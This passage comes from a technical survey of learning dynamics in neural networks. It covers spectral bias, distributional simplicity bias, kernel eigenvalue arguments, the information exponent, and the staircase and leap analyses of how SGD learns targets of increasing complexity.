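The paper's main text gives the figures 0.80 and 0.31 for the other CIFAR-10 task, but the table follows the appendix. The MNIST result is the weakest, since the random classifier already explains about half. In the sinusoid task, each input is 100 Gaussian numbers and the label is the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where w and w′ are perpendicular directions. Nakkiran and colleagues used ReLU networks, convolutional for images and fully connected for the sinusoid task, and trained them with plain SGD.

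After this point, μ stayed level even as the network went on to fit every training example. The networks therefore kept the linear part, unlike the diagonal linear network in Pesme and Flammarion's example, which dropped its first coordinate and relearned it later. Nakkiran and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network on the harder CIFAR-10 task and used convolutional networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers as the simpler classifiers. The simpler classifiers explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its performance at the corresponding steps, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for random classifiers of equal accuracy. The phases were less distinct for 4 and 6 layers.

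"Linear classifier first" is close to "degree one first" but not equivalent to it. A linear classifier outputs the sign of u·x. For Gaussian inputs, the sign function has Hermite components of every odd degree, and degree one makes up only 2/π, or 64%, of its average square. Nakkiran and colleagues also stress that the network itself needn't be linear at this stage. In one small example, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, although the network's decision boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the training data. Beyond the linear stage, they ranked classifiers by number of layers, which has no fixed relation to degree, and they left open which measure of complexity is right.

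### Low frequencies first

Frequency here means how fast the network's output oscillates as the input changes, not fine detail within an image. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a function of one variable, the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50. They used 200 evenly spaced training points and ran 80,000 steps. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first. They trained with Adam on the full dataset to avoid sampling noise, so this experiment doesn't test SGD.

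In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, and the network still learned the slow waves first. The size of the error therefore can't be the only cause of the order, because a wave of amplitude 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much to the squared loss as a wave of amplitude 1. A common explanation is that gradient descent removes the largest errors first, and *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) gives it for neural networks that forecast physical systems. The network must also be able to change some components faster than others. Rahaman and colleagues derive this from the shape of ReLU functions. The Fourier components of these functions shrink as a power of the frequency, and so does the rate at which a small change in the weights alters each component.

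Networks also learn low frequencies first on image data, where a full Fourier transform takes too much computation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, measured this in two ways. The first tracked single frequencies along the direction in which the input images vary most. The second averaged the labels of nearby training images, with weights that fall off with distance, and took the smoothed labels as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs the same way and compared the relative errors of the two parts over training. In a tanh network on MNIST, and in a small ReLU network and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the error of the low-frequency part fell much faster. The result held for squared loss and cross-entropy, and for both SGD and full gradient descent. Xu and colleagues also solved a one-dimensional Poisson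 equation with a network and with the Jacobi method, a standard numerical solver. The Jacobi method removed the high-frequency errors first, so learning low frequencies first isn't inherent in iterative methods.

Spectral bias, the name Rahaman and colleagues gave the effect, also accounts for part of what Arpit and colleagues saw. Rahaman and colleagues added an oscillating noise function to the MNIST labels. When the noise had a high frequency, the validation loss dipped early, while the network had fitted only the true labels, and rose again as it fitted the noise. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) reports that a classifier's decision boundary also gains high frequencies late in training. Lower frequencies do not always accompany better generalisation, though. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs measured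 spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

Frequency and degree are related but different. They agree well when all inputs are +1 or −1. At those values x equals sin(πx/2), so a parity of k coordinates is a product of k sine waves, and its frequency rises with k. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why networks generalise poorly on the parity function, which has nearly all its weight at high frequencies. For a Gaussian variable z, the component of sin(ωz) at each odd degree k has average square e^(−ω²)ω^(2k)/k!. Degree one has 85% of the total when ω = 1, but by ω = 3 the weight is spread around degree nine. So a network that learns slow waves first will tend to learn low degrees first, but each wave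 contains many degrees.

The order in which a network learns frequencies also depends on where the data lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed the one-variable input on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and kept the target the same function of position along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the weaker the bias toward low frequencies was, because a function that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane.

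### Low-order statistics of the data first

Another approach is to train networks on imitations of a dataset and see how long they perform as well as a network trained on the real data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, built three imitations of CIFAR-10. In the crudest, the images of each class are Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real images of that class. The other two are more realistic and come from image generators, a GAN (trained against a network that classifies images as real or generated) and a diffusion model. They trained a ResNet18 on the real dataset and on each imitation, starting from the same weights, and tested all four copies on real images. The copy trained on Gaussian images matched the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, the GAN copy for about 1,000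 and the diffusion copy for about 2,000.

So the network gained nothing in its first 50 steps from any property of the images beyond each class's mean and covariance. Refinetti and colleagues call this the distributional simplicity bias. They found it in a two-layer network, three convolutional architectures and a vision transformer. They also found it in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it doesn't require small or random starting weights.

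Their simplest example shows that a network can learn from increasingly complex input statistics without learning a more complex function. A single neuron learns to separate two classes of points, so its decision boundary is a straight line throughout training. The line first turns perpendicular to the difference between the two class means. It then adjusts for the covariance within each class, and later for fourth-order statistics, which measure how the data differ from a Gaussian.

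Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks only on real data and used synthetic data only for testing. They edited images so that the mean and covariance of one class matched those of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. If a network relies on these statistics, it should assign an edited image to the new class. After about 1,000 training steps, a modern convolutional network did so for over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% expected by chance. Later in training, this share often fell below chance. Networks kept the linear classifier in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, but here they stopped relying on simple statistics that conflicted with the rest of the image.

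Belrose and colleagues extended the test to language with the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were saved throughout training. They generated two kinds of artificial text, one that preserves only how often each token (a word or a piece of one) occurs (unigrams) and one that preserves only how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs (bigrams). The models' loss reached its minimum on unigram text before it did on bigram text. Both minima came between steps 64 and 256, and the losses then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models they later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part.

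Belrose and colleagues proved that frequencies of token sequences are the moments of the data when each token is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1. In this encoding, any function of m tokens is a polynomial of degree at most m. A unigram model ignores the context, so its predictions have degree zero. A bigram model uses one previous token, so the scores it gives to each possible next token have degree one. Early in training, the Pythia models therefore went from degree zero to degree one. However, tokens in real text aren't independent, so the components of different degrees overlap.

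Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, went to higher orders using masked language modelling, in which a transformer predicts a hidden token from all the others. They describe text by many-body interactions, a term from physics. If tokens interact only in pairs, the scores for the hidden token are linear in the other tokens. With three-body interactions the scores are quadratic, and in general k-body interactions give scores of degree k − 1.

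To make text with a known maximum order of interaction, Rende and colleagues built a simplified transformer whose attention weights don't depend on the input and whose layers are separated by squaring. With n layers it can represent interactions of order up to 2^(n−1) + 1, which is 3, 9 and 33 for two, four and six layers. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of short stories, and sampled text from each. Then they trained a standard four-layer transformer on the original stories and tested it on the samples. Its loss stopped improving after about 10,000 steps on the third-order text and about 30,000 on the ninth-order text, but was still falling at 100,000 on the 33rd-order text. A small GPT-style model that predicts the next token reached its final loss on the low-order text within 500 steps and kept improving on the rest.

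The GPT-style model's loss on the original text falls in a single decline with no steps, so an order of learning can exist without being visible in the loss curve. Image networks do show steps when feature learning is very strong. The method's main weakness is the sampling. Rende and colleagues found that longer sampling gave similar losses, but they could not rule out leftover correlations in the artificial text.

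Rende and colleagues did see clear plateaus when they used SGD to train the three-layer simplified transformer on synthetic sequences of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 10 and only four-body interactions. The loss stalled at the value of the best two-body model, dropped, stalled at that of the best three-body model, and dropped again. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, and finally the first layer's.

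A two-layer model with numbers in place of tokens shows why. The prediction for the hidden number is

Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼ(Σₖ Aⱼₖxₖ)²

where b holds the last layer's weights and A the first layer's. If all weights start at zero, b moves at once and fits the best linear function. The gradient for A contains the factor Σₖ Aⱼₖxₖ, which is zero when A is zero, so A stays where it is. A small A grows only if the products xⱼxₖ correlate with the error that the linear fit leaves behind. For Gaussian data they don't, and the first layer has nothing to learn. With three-body interactions they can, and then A = 0 is a saddle. Here the loss really does pass from saddle to saddle in order of degree. But this architecture almost builds the order in, because squaring gives each degree its own set of weights. ReLU layers have no such separation.

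Related experiments use artificial grammars, whose sentences have a tree structure. Rende and colleagues cite Cagnetta and colleagues, who found that transformers learn correlations over longer and longer distances as the training set grows, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues, who saw a similar progression during training.

### Why fixed features give an order by degree

These experiments show low orders coming first but mostly don't explain why. In the fixed-feature regime, a short calculation gives the answer. Suppose the hidden weights wᵢ are random and stay put, and only the output weights aᵢ of f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) learn. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the output at any point x then obeys

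df(x)/dt = average over x′ of K(x, x′)·(f\*(x′) − f(x′)),

with K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′).

The kernel K(x, x′) gives how much an error at x′ changes the output at x. K stays fixed because the hidden weights don't move, so this equation is linear and has an exact solution. An eigenfunction of K is a function g for which averaging K(x, x′)g(x′) over x′ gives λg(x), where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The part of the error along each eigenfunction shrinks like e^(−λt), independently of the others. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias in these terms, with eigenfunctions in place of sine waves.

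Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimension is almost the same as Gaussian inputs, and the network is very wide. The random hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so K depends only on the angle between x and x′. By this symmetry, the eigenfunctions are the polynomials of each degree ℓ (with the lower-degree parts removed, as in the Hermite polynomials), and all those of the same degree share one eigenvalue λ_ℓ.

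The size of λ_ℓ follows from counting. The eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), which is the activation's average square. Degree ℓ contributes about σ_ℓ² to this sum, where σ_ℓ is the activation's Hermite coefficient. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! independent polynomials of degree ℓ, and each gets an equal part:

λ_ℓ ≈ σ_ℓ² · ℓ!/d^ℓ.

Learning the degree-ℓ part takes time of about 1/λ_ℓ, so the time grows in proportion to d^ℓ. For d = 100 and the shifted ReLU max(0, z − 0.5), the numbers are as follows.

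| Degree | Independent polynomials | Eigenvalue | Time for the error to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.039 | 26 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.00095 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 0.000012 | 81,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.00000003 | 33 million |

Each degree takes between 40 and 400 times as long to learn as the one before it. The loss on a target with all four degrees looks like a staircase when plotted against the logarithm of time, but not against time itself, because a sum of decaying exponentials always falls fastest at the start and then slows down. The loss can stay almost level for a long time, but it never starts to fall faster again, whereas the loss of a network leaving a saddle does. The fixed-feature theory thus predicts that lower degrees are learned first, without any saddles.

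The number of examples sets a similar limit. With n training examples, a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ). The polynomials of degree ℓ form a space of dimension B, the count in the table. Neither the kernel nor the inputs favour any direction in this space, so on average the n functions can account for at most a fraction n/B of any target of pure degree ℓ. With d = 100 and 1,000 examples, this is 20% of a quadratic target and 0.6% of a cubic one.

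Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the sharp version. If the number of samples n lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some small δ > 0, where d is the input dimension, then as d grows, kernel ridge regression does as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and no kernel method with this symmetry does better. The result holds for each target, not only the worst one. Depth doesn't remove the limit in the fixed-feature regime, because the kernels of deep fully connected networks have the same symmetry.

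With unlimited data, width limits the degree in the same way. A model with N random hidden neurons and trained output weights has N trainable parameters, and it fits degree ℓ only once N exceeds about d^ℓ. If the hidden weights are also trained, with the network linearized around their starting values, the model has d trainable parameters per neuron and reaches one degree higher. In Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, random features with up to d = 100 inputs did no better than a constant prediction on a simple quadratic target. The linearized model could learn the quadratic, but it also did no better than a constant on a cubic target with d = 30 and d = 50. They used the shifted ReLU because the plain ReLU has no degree-three component, so λ₃ is zero and random features without biases never learn a cubic part.

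Later work extended the calculation. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) computes the average error of kernel regression at finite sample sizes from the kernel's eigenvalues. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) analyzes gradient flow on a finite sample, where training time and the number of examples both limit the degree the model can learn. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), by Misiakiewicz and Montanari, gives a textbook account.

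### Learning a hidden direction from fewer examples

The fixed-feature theory has trouble with targets that depend on a few hidden directions. For a kernel of this type, every cubic target is equally hard. When d = 100, a cubic function of one direction u is determined by the 100 entries of u and the shape of a one-variable curve, but the kernel method still has to estimate 171,600 coefficients.

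The target f\*(x) = u·x + He₃(u·x), learned from 5,000 examples, shows how much this matters. Ordinary linear regression estimates u from the linear part. Its error in each of the 99 directions perpendicular to u has a variance of about 1/5,000, so the estimated direction has an overlap of 0.99 with the true one. A cubic polynomial along the estimated direction then captures about 0.99⁶, or 94%, of the cubic part. A kernel method with the same examples captures at most 3% of it on average.

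A network can do something similar by turning its hidden weights towards u, but the kernel calculation assumes that this does not happen. Ghorbani and colleagues gave a network hidden weights that pointed along the coordinate axes, the right choice for their cubic target, and fitted only the output weights. The error fell well below that of a constant prediction, which the linearised models had failed to achieve. The researchers chose the hidden weights using knowledge of the target, so the simulation shows that a network of moderate width can represent the function, but not whether SGD would find those weights.

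## Staircase functions and the leap, 2021 to 2023

When a target depends on one hidden direction, the time SGD takes to find it depends on the lowest degree in the link function, and can be so long that almost all of training is one plateau. When a target depends on several directions, finding some of them can make the others easier to find, and training can then pass through several plateaus.

### Waiting for one direction

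Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed a single neuron f(w·x) whose weight vector w has length one. The target is f(u·x), with the same function f and an unknown unit vector u, and each input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Online SGD updates w on one new example at a time and rescales it to length one. Since f is known, SGD only has to learn the direction u. The overlap s = w·u measures progress and is about 0 at a random start and 1 at the solution.

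Averaged over the inputs, and leaving out a constant for label noise, the loss depends only on s:

L(s) = Σⱼ φⱼ²(1 − s^j),

where φⱼ is the degree-j Hermite coefficient of f. Ben Arous and colleagues define the information exponent as the order k of the first nonzero derivative of L at s = 0, which in this model agrees with the definition given earlier. Gradient flow on the sphere gives

ds/dt = (1 − s²) Σⱼ jφⱼ²s^(j−1),

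which is about kφₖ²s^(k−1) while s is small.

At a random start, the overlap is about 1/√d. If k = 1, it grows at a constant rate at first. If k = 2, it grows exponentially, like the modes of a linear network, and the time it takes to become large is proportional to ln d. If k is 3 or more, the growth rate depends on a higher power of the overlap, which starts small, and the time is proportional to d^((k−2)/2).

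For f = He₃ and d = 1,000, the overlap s starts near 0.032. It reaches 0.1 after 7.2 units of time, when the loss has fallen by only a thousandth. It reaches 0.5 after 10 units and 0.99 one unit later. The starting region is a saddle, and it is flatter than the one in two-layer linear networks because the second derivative of the loss is zero there as well as the first.

The randomness of individual examples lengthens the wait further. Let η be the step size and T the number of steps. The noise in each step moves s up or down by about η, which adds up to about η√T. This has to stay below the starting overlap 1/√d, or the noise drowns the signal, so η²T can be at most about 1/d. The drift, on the other hand, needs a total time ηT of about d^((k−2)/2). Together these give

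T = (ηT)² / (η²T) ≥ d^(k−2) · d = d^(k−1).

The matching step size is about d^(−k/2). For d = 1,000 and k = 3, that is about 0.00003, and SGD needs about a million steps and as many examples.

| Information exponent | Example of f | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³, sigmoid, ReLU | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d ln d | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | He₄ | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

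The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these example counts are sharp up to powers of ln d. The overlap converges to 1 with more examples and stays near zero throughout with fewer. The lower bound for k ≥ 3 assumes a step size at most about the size derived above. For steps as large as a constant divided by d, they prove only that SGD needs at least d^(k/2) examples. They also assume a positive starting overlap, because for odd k the drift from a negative start only brings s back towards zero.

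Once the overlap reaches a constant size, the rest of training takes only about d examples, whatever k is. In simulations with d = 3,000 and f = z³ − 3z, runs from random starts used almost all of 90 million examples to reach a sizeable overlap. Runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 needed fewer than 1.5 million.

SGD takes about d times longer to learn z³ − 3z than z³. This is because z³ equals 3He₁ + √6He₃, and its linear part gives a gradient that does not shrink with s. Subtracting 3z removes this part. The ReLU also has a linear part, so a single-ReLU target causes no long plateau of this kind.

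If the neuron's activation g differs from the link function f, the part of the loss that depends on s contains the product of their degree-j coefficients instead of φⱼ². In one of Ben Arous and colleagues' examples, this part is −s² + s⁴, and SGD settles at an overlap of about 0.71. When f is He₂ and g is linear, every product is zero, so the loss is flat and w moves at random. For the same reason, a ReLU neuron without a bias receives no signal from the target He₃(u·x).

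The number of steps a plateau lasts also depends on the batch size. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* reports that in two-layer networks, batches of up to about d^(k/2) examples reduce the number of training steps without changing the total number of examples. For d = 1,000 and k = 3, the same million examples would then take about 32 steps of 32,000 examples each.

### Staircases of products

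With one hidden direction there is only one plateau of this kind. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, looked at targets with several relevant inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. They compared the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

with its last term alone, the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. There were 30 inputs, and they used the same network for both targets, a five-layer ReLU network of width 40 with residual connections (each layer adds its output to its input). With plain SGD at a constant step size, the network learned the staircase almost perfectly, but on the single product it never did better than a trivial prediction. They also tracked the network's coefficient for each of the ten products. On the staircase, the coefficients rose in order of degree.

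The extra terms help by reducing the number of products a learner has to test. There are 30,045,015 products of ten inputs out of 30, and a learner that tested them one by one might have to try nearly all of them. With the staircase, the learner first finds x₁ among 30 single inputs, then x₁x₂ among the 29 pairs that contain x₁, and so on. It needs at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 tests.

The theorem in this paper covers functions with the staircase property, meaning that every product of two or more inputs in the target contains another of the target's products with exactly one input fewer. If the target has s products with coefficients between 1/M and M in absolute value, a suitable network learns it with time and examples polynomial in s, M and the number of inputs.

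This network differs a lot from the one in the experiment. Its neurons square their input, its layers have sparse random connections, and all its weights start at zero. The algorithm trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer, and perturbs the weights to leave saddles. Squaring makes it easy to build the next product, because (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, and a neuron in the next layer can then form (x₁x₂ + x₃)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃. The theorem shows that this kind of hierarchy helps one gradient-based method, while the evidence for ReLU networks and ordinary SGD comes from the experiment.

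### One new coordinate at a time

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, moved to two-layer networks with the mean-field initialisation and batch SGD. They considered targets that depend on a fixed number P of unknown coordinates z₁, …, z_P of a d-dimensional ±1 input, and asked which of these targets such a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d.

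Each hidden weight on a relevant coordinate starts at about 1/√d, which is negligible when d is large. Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD with a number of examples proportional to d then behaves like gradient flow on a network that has only the P relevant coordinates and whose hidden weights start at exactly zero. The question is then whether these weights can move away from zero.

The target h pushes the weight wⱼ by an amount proportional to the average of h(z)·zⱼ·σ′(w·z). The network's own output adds nothing for a coordinate whose weights are all zero, since the output doesn't depend on that coordinate. Three targets show what can happen:

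- For h = z₁z₂z₃, the push on w₁ is the average of z₂z₃ times a constant, which is zero. The same holds for w₂ and w₃, so nothing ever moves.
- For h = z₁ + z₁z₂, the first term moves w₁ immediately. The push on w₂ is then the average of z₁σ′(w₁z₁). This is zero at the start but, for a suitable activation, becomes nonzero as soon as w₁ has moved.
- For h = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, w₁ moves, but the push on w₂ is the average of z₁z₃σ′(w₁z₁), which is zero because z₃ is still independent of everything else. The weight w₃ is stuck for the same reason, since each of the two needs the other to move first.

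A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its products so that each contains at most one coordinate that no earlier product contains. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has this property, although it jumps from degree one to degree four. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ doesn't, because z₃z₄ adds two new coordinates at once. So by 2022 the condition concerned how many new coordinates each product adds, rather than its degree.

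Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to d, and nearly sufficient. For plain staircases, the proof works for smooth activations whose derivatives at zero, up to order P, are all nonzero. For other functions with the property, it uses generic polynomial activations and excludes a measure-zero set of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. In z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, exchanging z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ leaves the function unchanged, so every neuron keeps equal weights on z₁ and z₂, and on z₃ and z₄. The network's output then depends only on the sums z₁ + z₂ and z₃ + z₄. When both sums are zero, the target can be 2 or −2, but the network gives the same output in both cases. Making the coefficients slightly unequal removes the symmetry.

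Linear (fixed-feature) methods need at least about d³ examples to learn either z₁z₂z₃ or z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, so the lower-order terms don't help them. For d = 1,000, this is on the order of a billion examples, while a network trained by SGD needs some multiple of a thousand for the second target.

### The leap

The merged-staircase property separates targets that SGD can learn with about d examples from those it can't. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues replaced it with a number, the leap, that also measures how hard the remaining targets are to learn. They write the target as a sum of products (of coordinates for ±1 inputs, and of Hermite polynomials for Gaussian inputs) and put the products in some order. For each product, they count the coordinates that no earlier product contains. With Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so a new z₁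 in He₃(z₁) counts as three. The largest count is the leap for that order, and the leap of the target is the smallest of these values over all orders.

| Target | Inputs | New coordinates per term | Leap | Degree | Predicted SGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | ±1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | d |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₂z₃z₄ | ±1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | d |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄ | ±1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | d² |
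| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | ±1 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 6 | d³ |
| He₃(z₁) | Gaussian | 3 | 3 | 3 | d² |
| He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂) + He₂(z₃) + He₃(z₁)He₈(z₃) | Gaussian | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 11 | d |

The last target has degree eleven but a leap of only two, because every coordinate in its final term has already been learned. For a single-index target, the leap is the information exponent. The information exponent describes only the first escape, whereas the leap also accounts for every later one.

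The 2023 paper conjectures that a fully connected network with a rotation-invariant random start reaches a small error only after about d^max(Leap−1, 1) steps of online SGD. It gives the total time as d^max(Leap, 2), which is larger by one power of d because each step computes a gradient with d entries for every neuron. For a target of leap three and d = 1,000, this gives a million steps and a billion operations per neuron. Even a target of leap one needs about d steps, since estimating a direction in d dimensions takes about d examples and each step uses one.

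The exponent Leap − 1 arises for the same reason as k − 1 does for a single direction. If a product contains D unknown coordinates, the gradient for the weight on any one of them contains the other D − 1 weights as factors, each about 1/√d. The drift and noise calculation above then gives d^(D−1) steps again. Meanwhile, the weights on irrelevant coordinates stay near 1/√d.

Adding a term to a target can greatly reduce the number of steps SGD needs to learn it. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap four and should take about d³ steps, or a billion for d = 1,000. Adding the term z₁z₂ lowers the leap to two and the predicted number of steps to about a thousand, up to constants and logarithms. A linear method needs on the order of d⁴ examples for either target.

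For Gaussian inputs, the leap depends on the choice of coordinate axes. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has leap one in its original coordinates. In the rotated coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it becomes √2u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2, where u₂ appears only squared, so the leap is two. Neither the Gaussian distribution nor a network with rotation-invariant initialization favors any set of axes, so Abbe and colleagues argue that the right measure is the largest leap over all rotations. By this measure, a sum of two ReLU neurons with perpendicular weights has leap two.

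### A lower bound for learning from correlations

The correlational statistical query model helps determine whether the conjectured time is a property of SGD or of the problem. In this model, an algorithm chooses a function g(x) and receives the average of y·g(x), where y is the label, with an error of up to some tolerance τ, but has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this model because the label enters the gradient only through the average of y times the derivative of the network's output.

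Suppose the target is an unknown product of k out of d inputs. These products are orthogonal, so a function g with average square one can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. A zero answer to a query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. There are 3,921,225 products of four inputs out of 100, so with τ = 0.1 an algorithm may need about 39,000 queries. At a fixed tolerance τ, the number of queries grows like d^k. When the target also contains the term x₁, the algorithm can find this input with d queries and then search for the others.

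Abbe and colleagues proved that for ±1 inputs, the complexity of learning in this model is at least a constant times d^Leap, which matches the conjectured total time for SGD. For Gaussian inputs, they proved a lower bound of only order d^(Leap/2), but they conjecture that the d^Leap bound also holds.

The bound covers algorithms that use noisy averages, so it does not formally apply to online SGD, which uses one example at a time. It also does not cover algorithms that use the labels in other ways. Abbe and colleagues note that a 2020 algorithm by Chen and Meka learns polynomials of a few Gaussian directions from about d examples, regardless of the leap. Even SGD can do better than the bound if it reuses its batches.

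### Four drops in one training run

The clearest simulation in the 2023 paper has the target

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄

with 100 inputs of ±1. The network has 300 hidden neurons with a shifted sigmoid activation, and online SGD trains both layers at once with a constant step size of 0.004. The terms have degrees 1, 5, 9 and 14 and add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates.

| Term learned | New coordinates | Steps, in powers of d | For d = 100 | Loss afterwards |
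|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | d | 100 | 1.5 |
| z₁⋯z₅ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| z₁⋯z₉ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| z₁⋯z₁₄ | 5 | d⁴ | 100,000,000 | 0 |

The last column shows what the loss would be if the network learned each term completely before starting the next. Every term has an average square of one, so each contributes ½ to the loss, which starts at 2. In the simulation, the test error falls in this order, with plateaus roughly as long as the table gives. The second and third waits have the same order of magnitude, although the degree rises from five to nine. If degree controlled the time, as it does for a linear method, the last term would require on the order of 100¹⁴ = 10²⁸ examples.

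Other runs used residual networks with five fully connected layers. On z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂⋯z₆ with 50, 100, 200 and 400 inputs, the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs grew. With ReLU activations, 50 inputs and the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₁z₂⋯z₈, the loss again fell in steps, and the first layer's weights picked up the relevant coordinates in the same order. So a ReLU network can show this behaviour, at least on ±1 inputs and on targets designed to have large leaps. On Gaussian inputs with d = 500, a network got stuck on a plateau when the target was He₃(z₁) but not when it was He₁(z₁) + He₃(z₁).

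A two-layer sigmoid network trained on the leap-one target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, with 50 inputs of ±1, aligned its weights with the relevant coordinates in under 5,000 steps, with no saddles. A target can therefore have terms of clearly increasing degree without producing plateaus. When the inputs were Gaussian, the two-layer network found the coordinates quickly but had trouble fitting the three terms, and a five-layer network did better. The leap measures the difficulty of finding the relevant directions, but not of fitting the function along them.

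### What the theorem assumes

The 2023 paper proves a special case of the conjecture. Here D is the degree of the target polynomial, L is its leap, and C is a constant whose value may change each time it appears.

- The activation has D + 3 derivatives. A constant K bounds the activation and all these derivatives, and each of its Hermite coefficients from degree 0 to D is larger than 1/K in size.
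- The inputs are Gaussian, and the relevant directions are coordinates of the input, not arbitrary directions.
- The target is a sum of nested products of Hermite polynomials, each of which contains the previous one and adds at least two new coordinates, counted with multiplicity.
- Every hidden weight starts at 1/√d or −1/√d. The biases are small and never change. The output weights start at κ or −κ, with κ at most 1/(Cd^C).
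- SGD first trains only the hidden weights, for Cd^(L−1)(ln d)^C steps with a step size of 1/(Cκd^(L/2)(ln d)^C).
- During this phase, a projection follows every step. It rescales the weights that have so far stayed below a threshold so that together they have length one, and it cuts off all weights at a maximum size.
- SGD then trains only the output weights, with a penalty on their size, for a number of steps that depends on the desired error but not on d.

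The first condition excludes most common activations. The ReLU is unbounded, has a kink at zero, and has zero Hermite coefficients at odd degrees from three on. Tanh and the plain sigmoid are smooth and bounded, but their even-degree coefficients are all zero, except the sigmoid's at degree zero. Shifting the sigmoid fixes this for almost every shift, so the simulation above used a shifted sigmoid.

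Under these assumptions, Abbe and colleagues proved that the hidden weights of suitable neurons align with the relevant coordinates, one group after another. A neuron is suitable if its random initial signs fit every term, and they fit each term with probability 1/2. The proof that the network then fits the target covers only sums of plain nested products, such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and the single terms z₁z₂⋯z_D and He_D(z₁). For the sums, it shows that some activation in the class works, not that all of them do.

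The theorem proves the order in which the network finds the coordinates, but it doesn't show a staircase in the loss. The evidence that the loss falls as the network finds each coordinate comes from the simulations. In the theorem, κ is so small that the network's output stays close to zero throughout the first phase, so the loss hardly moves until SGD starts on the output weights. The tiny κ also keeps the neurons from influencing each other, which makes the proof manageable.

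The theorem and the simulation also differ in how long the intermediate stages take. A step size small enough for the largest leap makes the smaller leaps slower than necessary. In the theorem, a leap of size l takes about d^((l+L)/2−1) steps, which is ten million for l = 4, L = 5 and d = 100. The simulation took about one million with a constant step size. Abbe and colleagues can prove the faster rate if the step size changes during training and the leaps grow from one stage to the next. They suspect that training both layers together somehow limits the noise, but their methods can't handle that case. They also left open whether the saddle-to-saddle picture holds when a large leap comes before a smaller one.

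### From a series of saddles to an eigendecomposition

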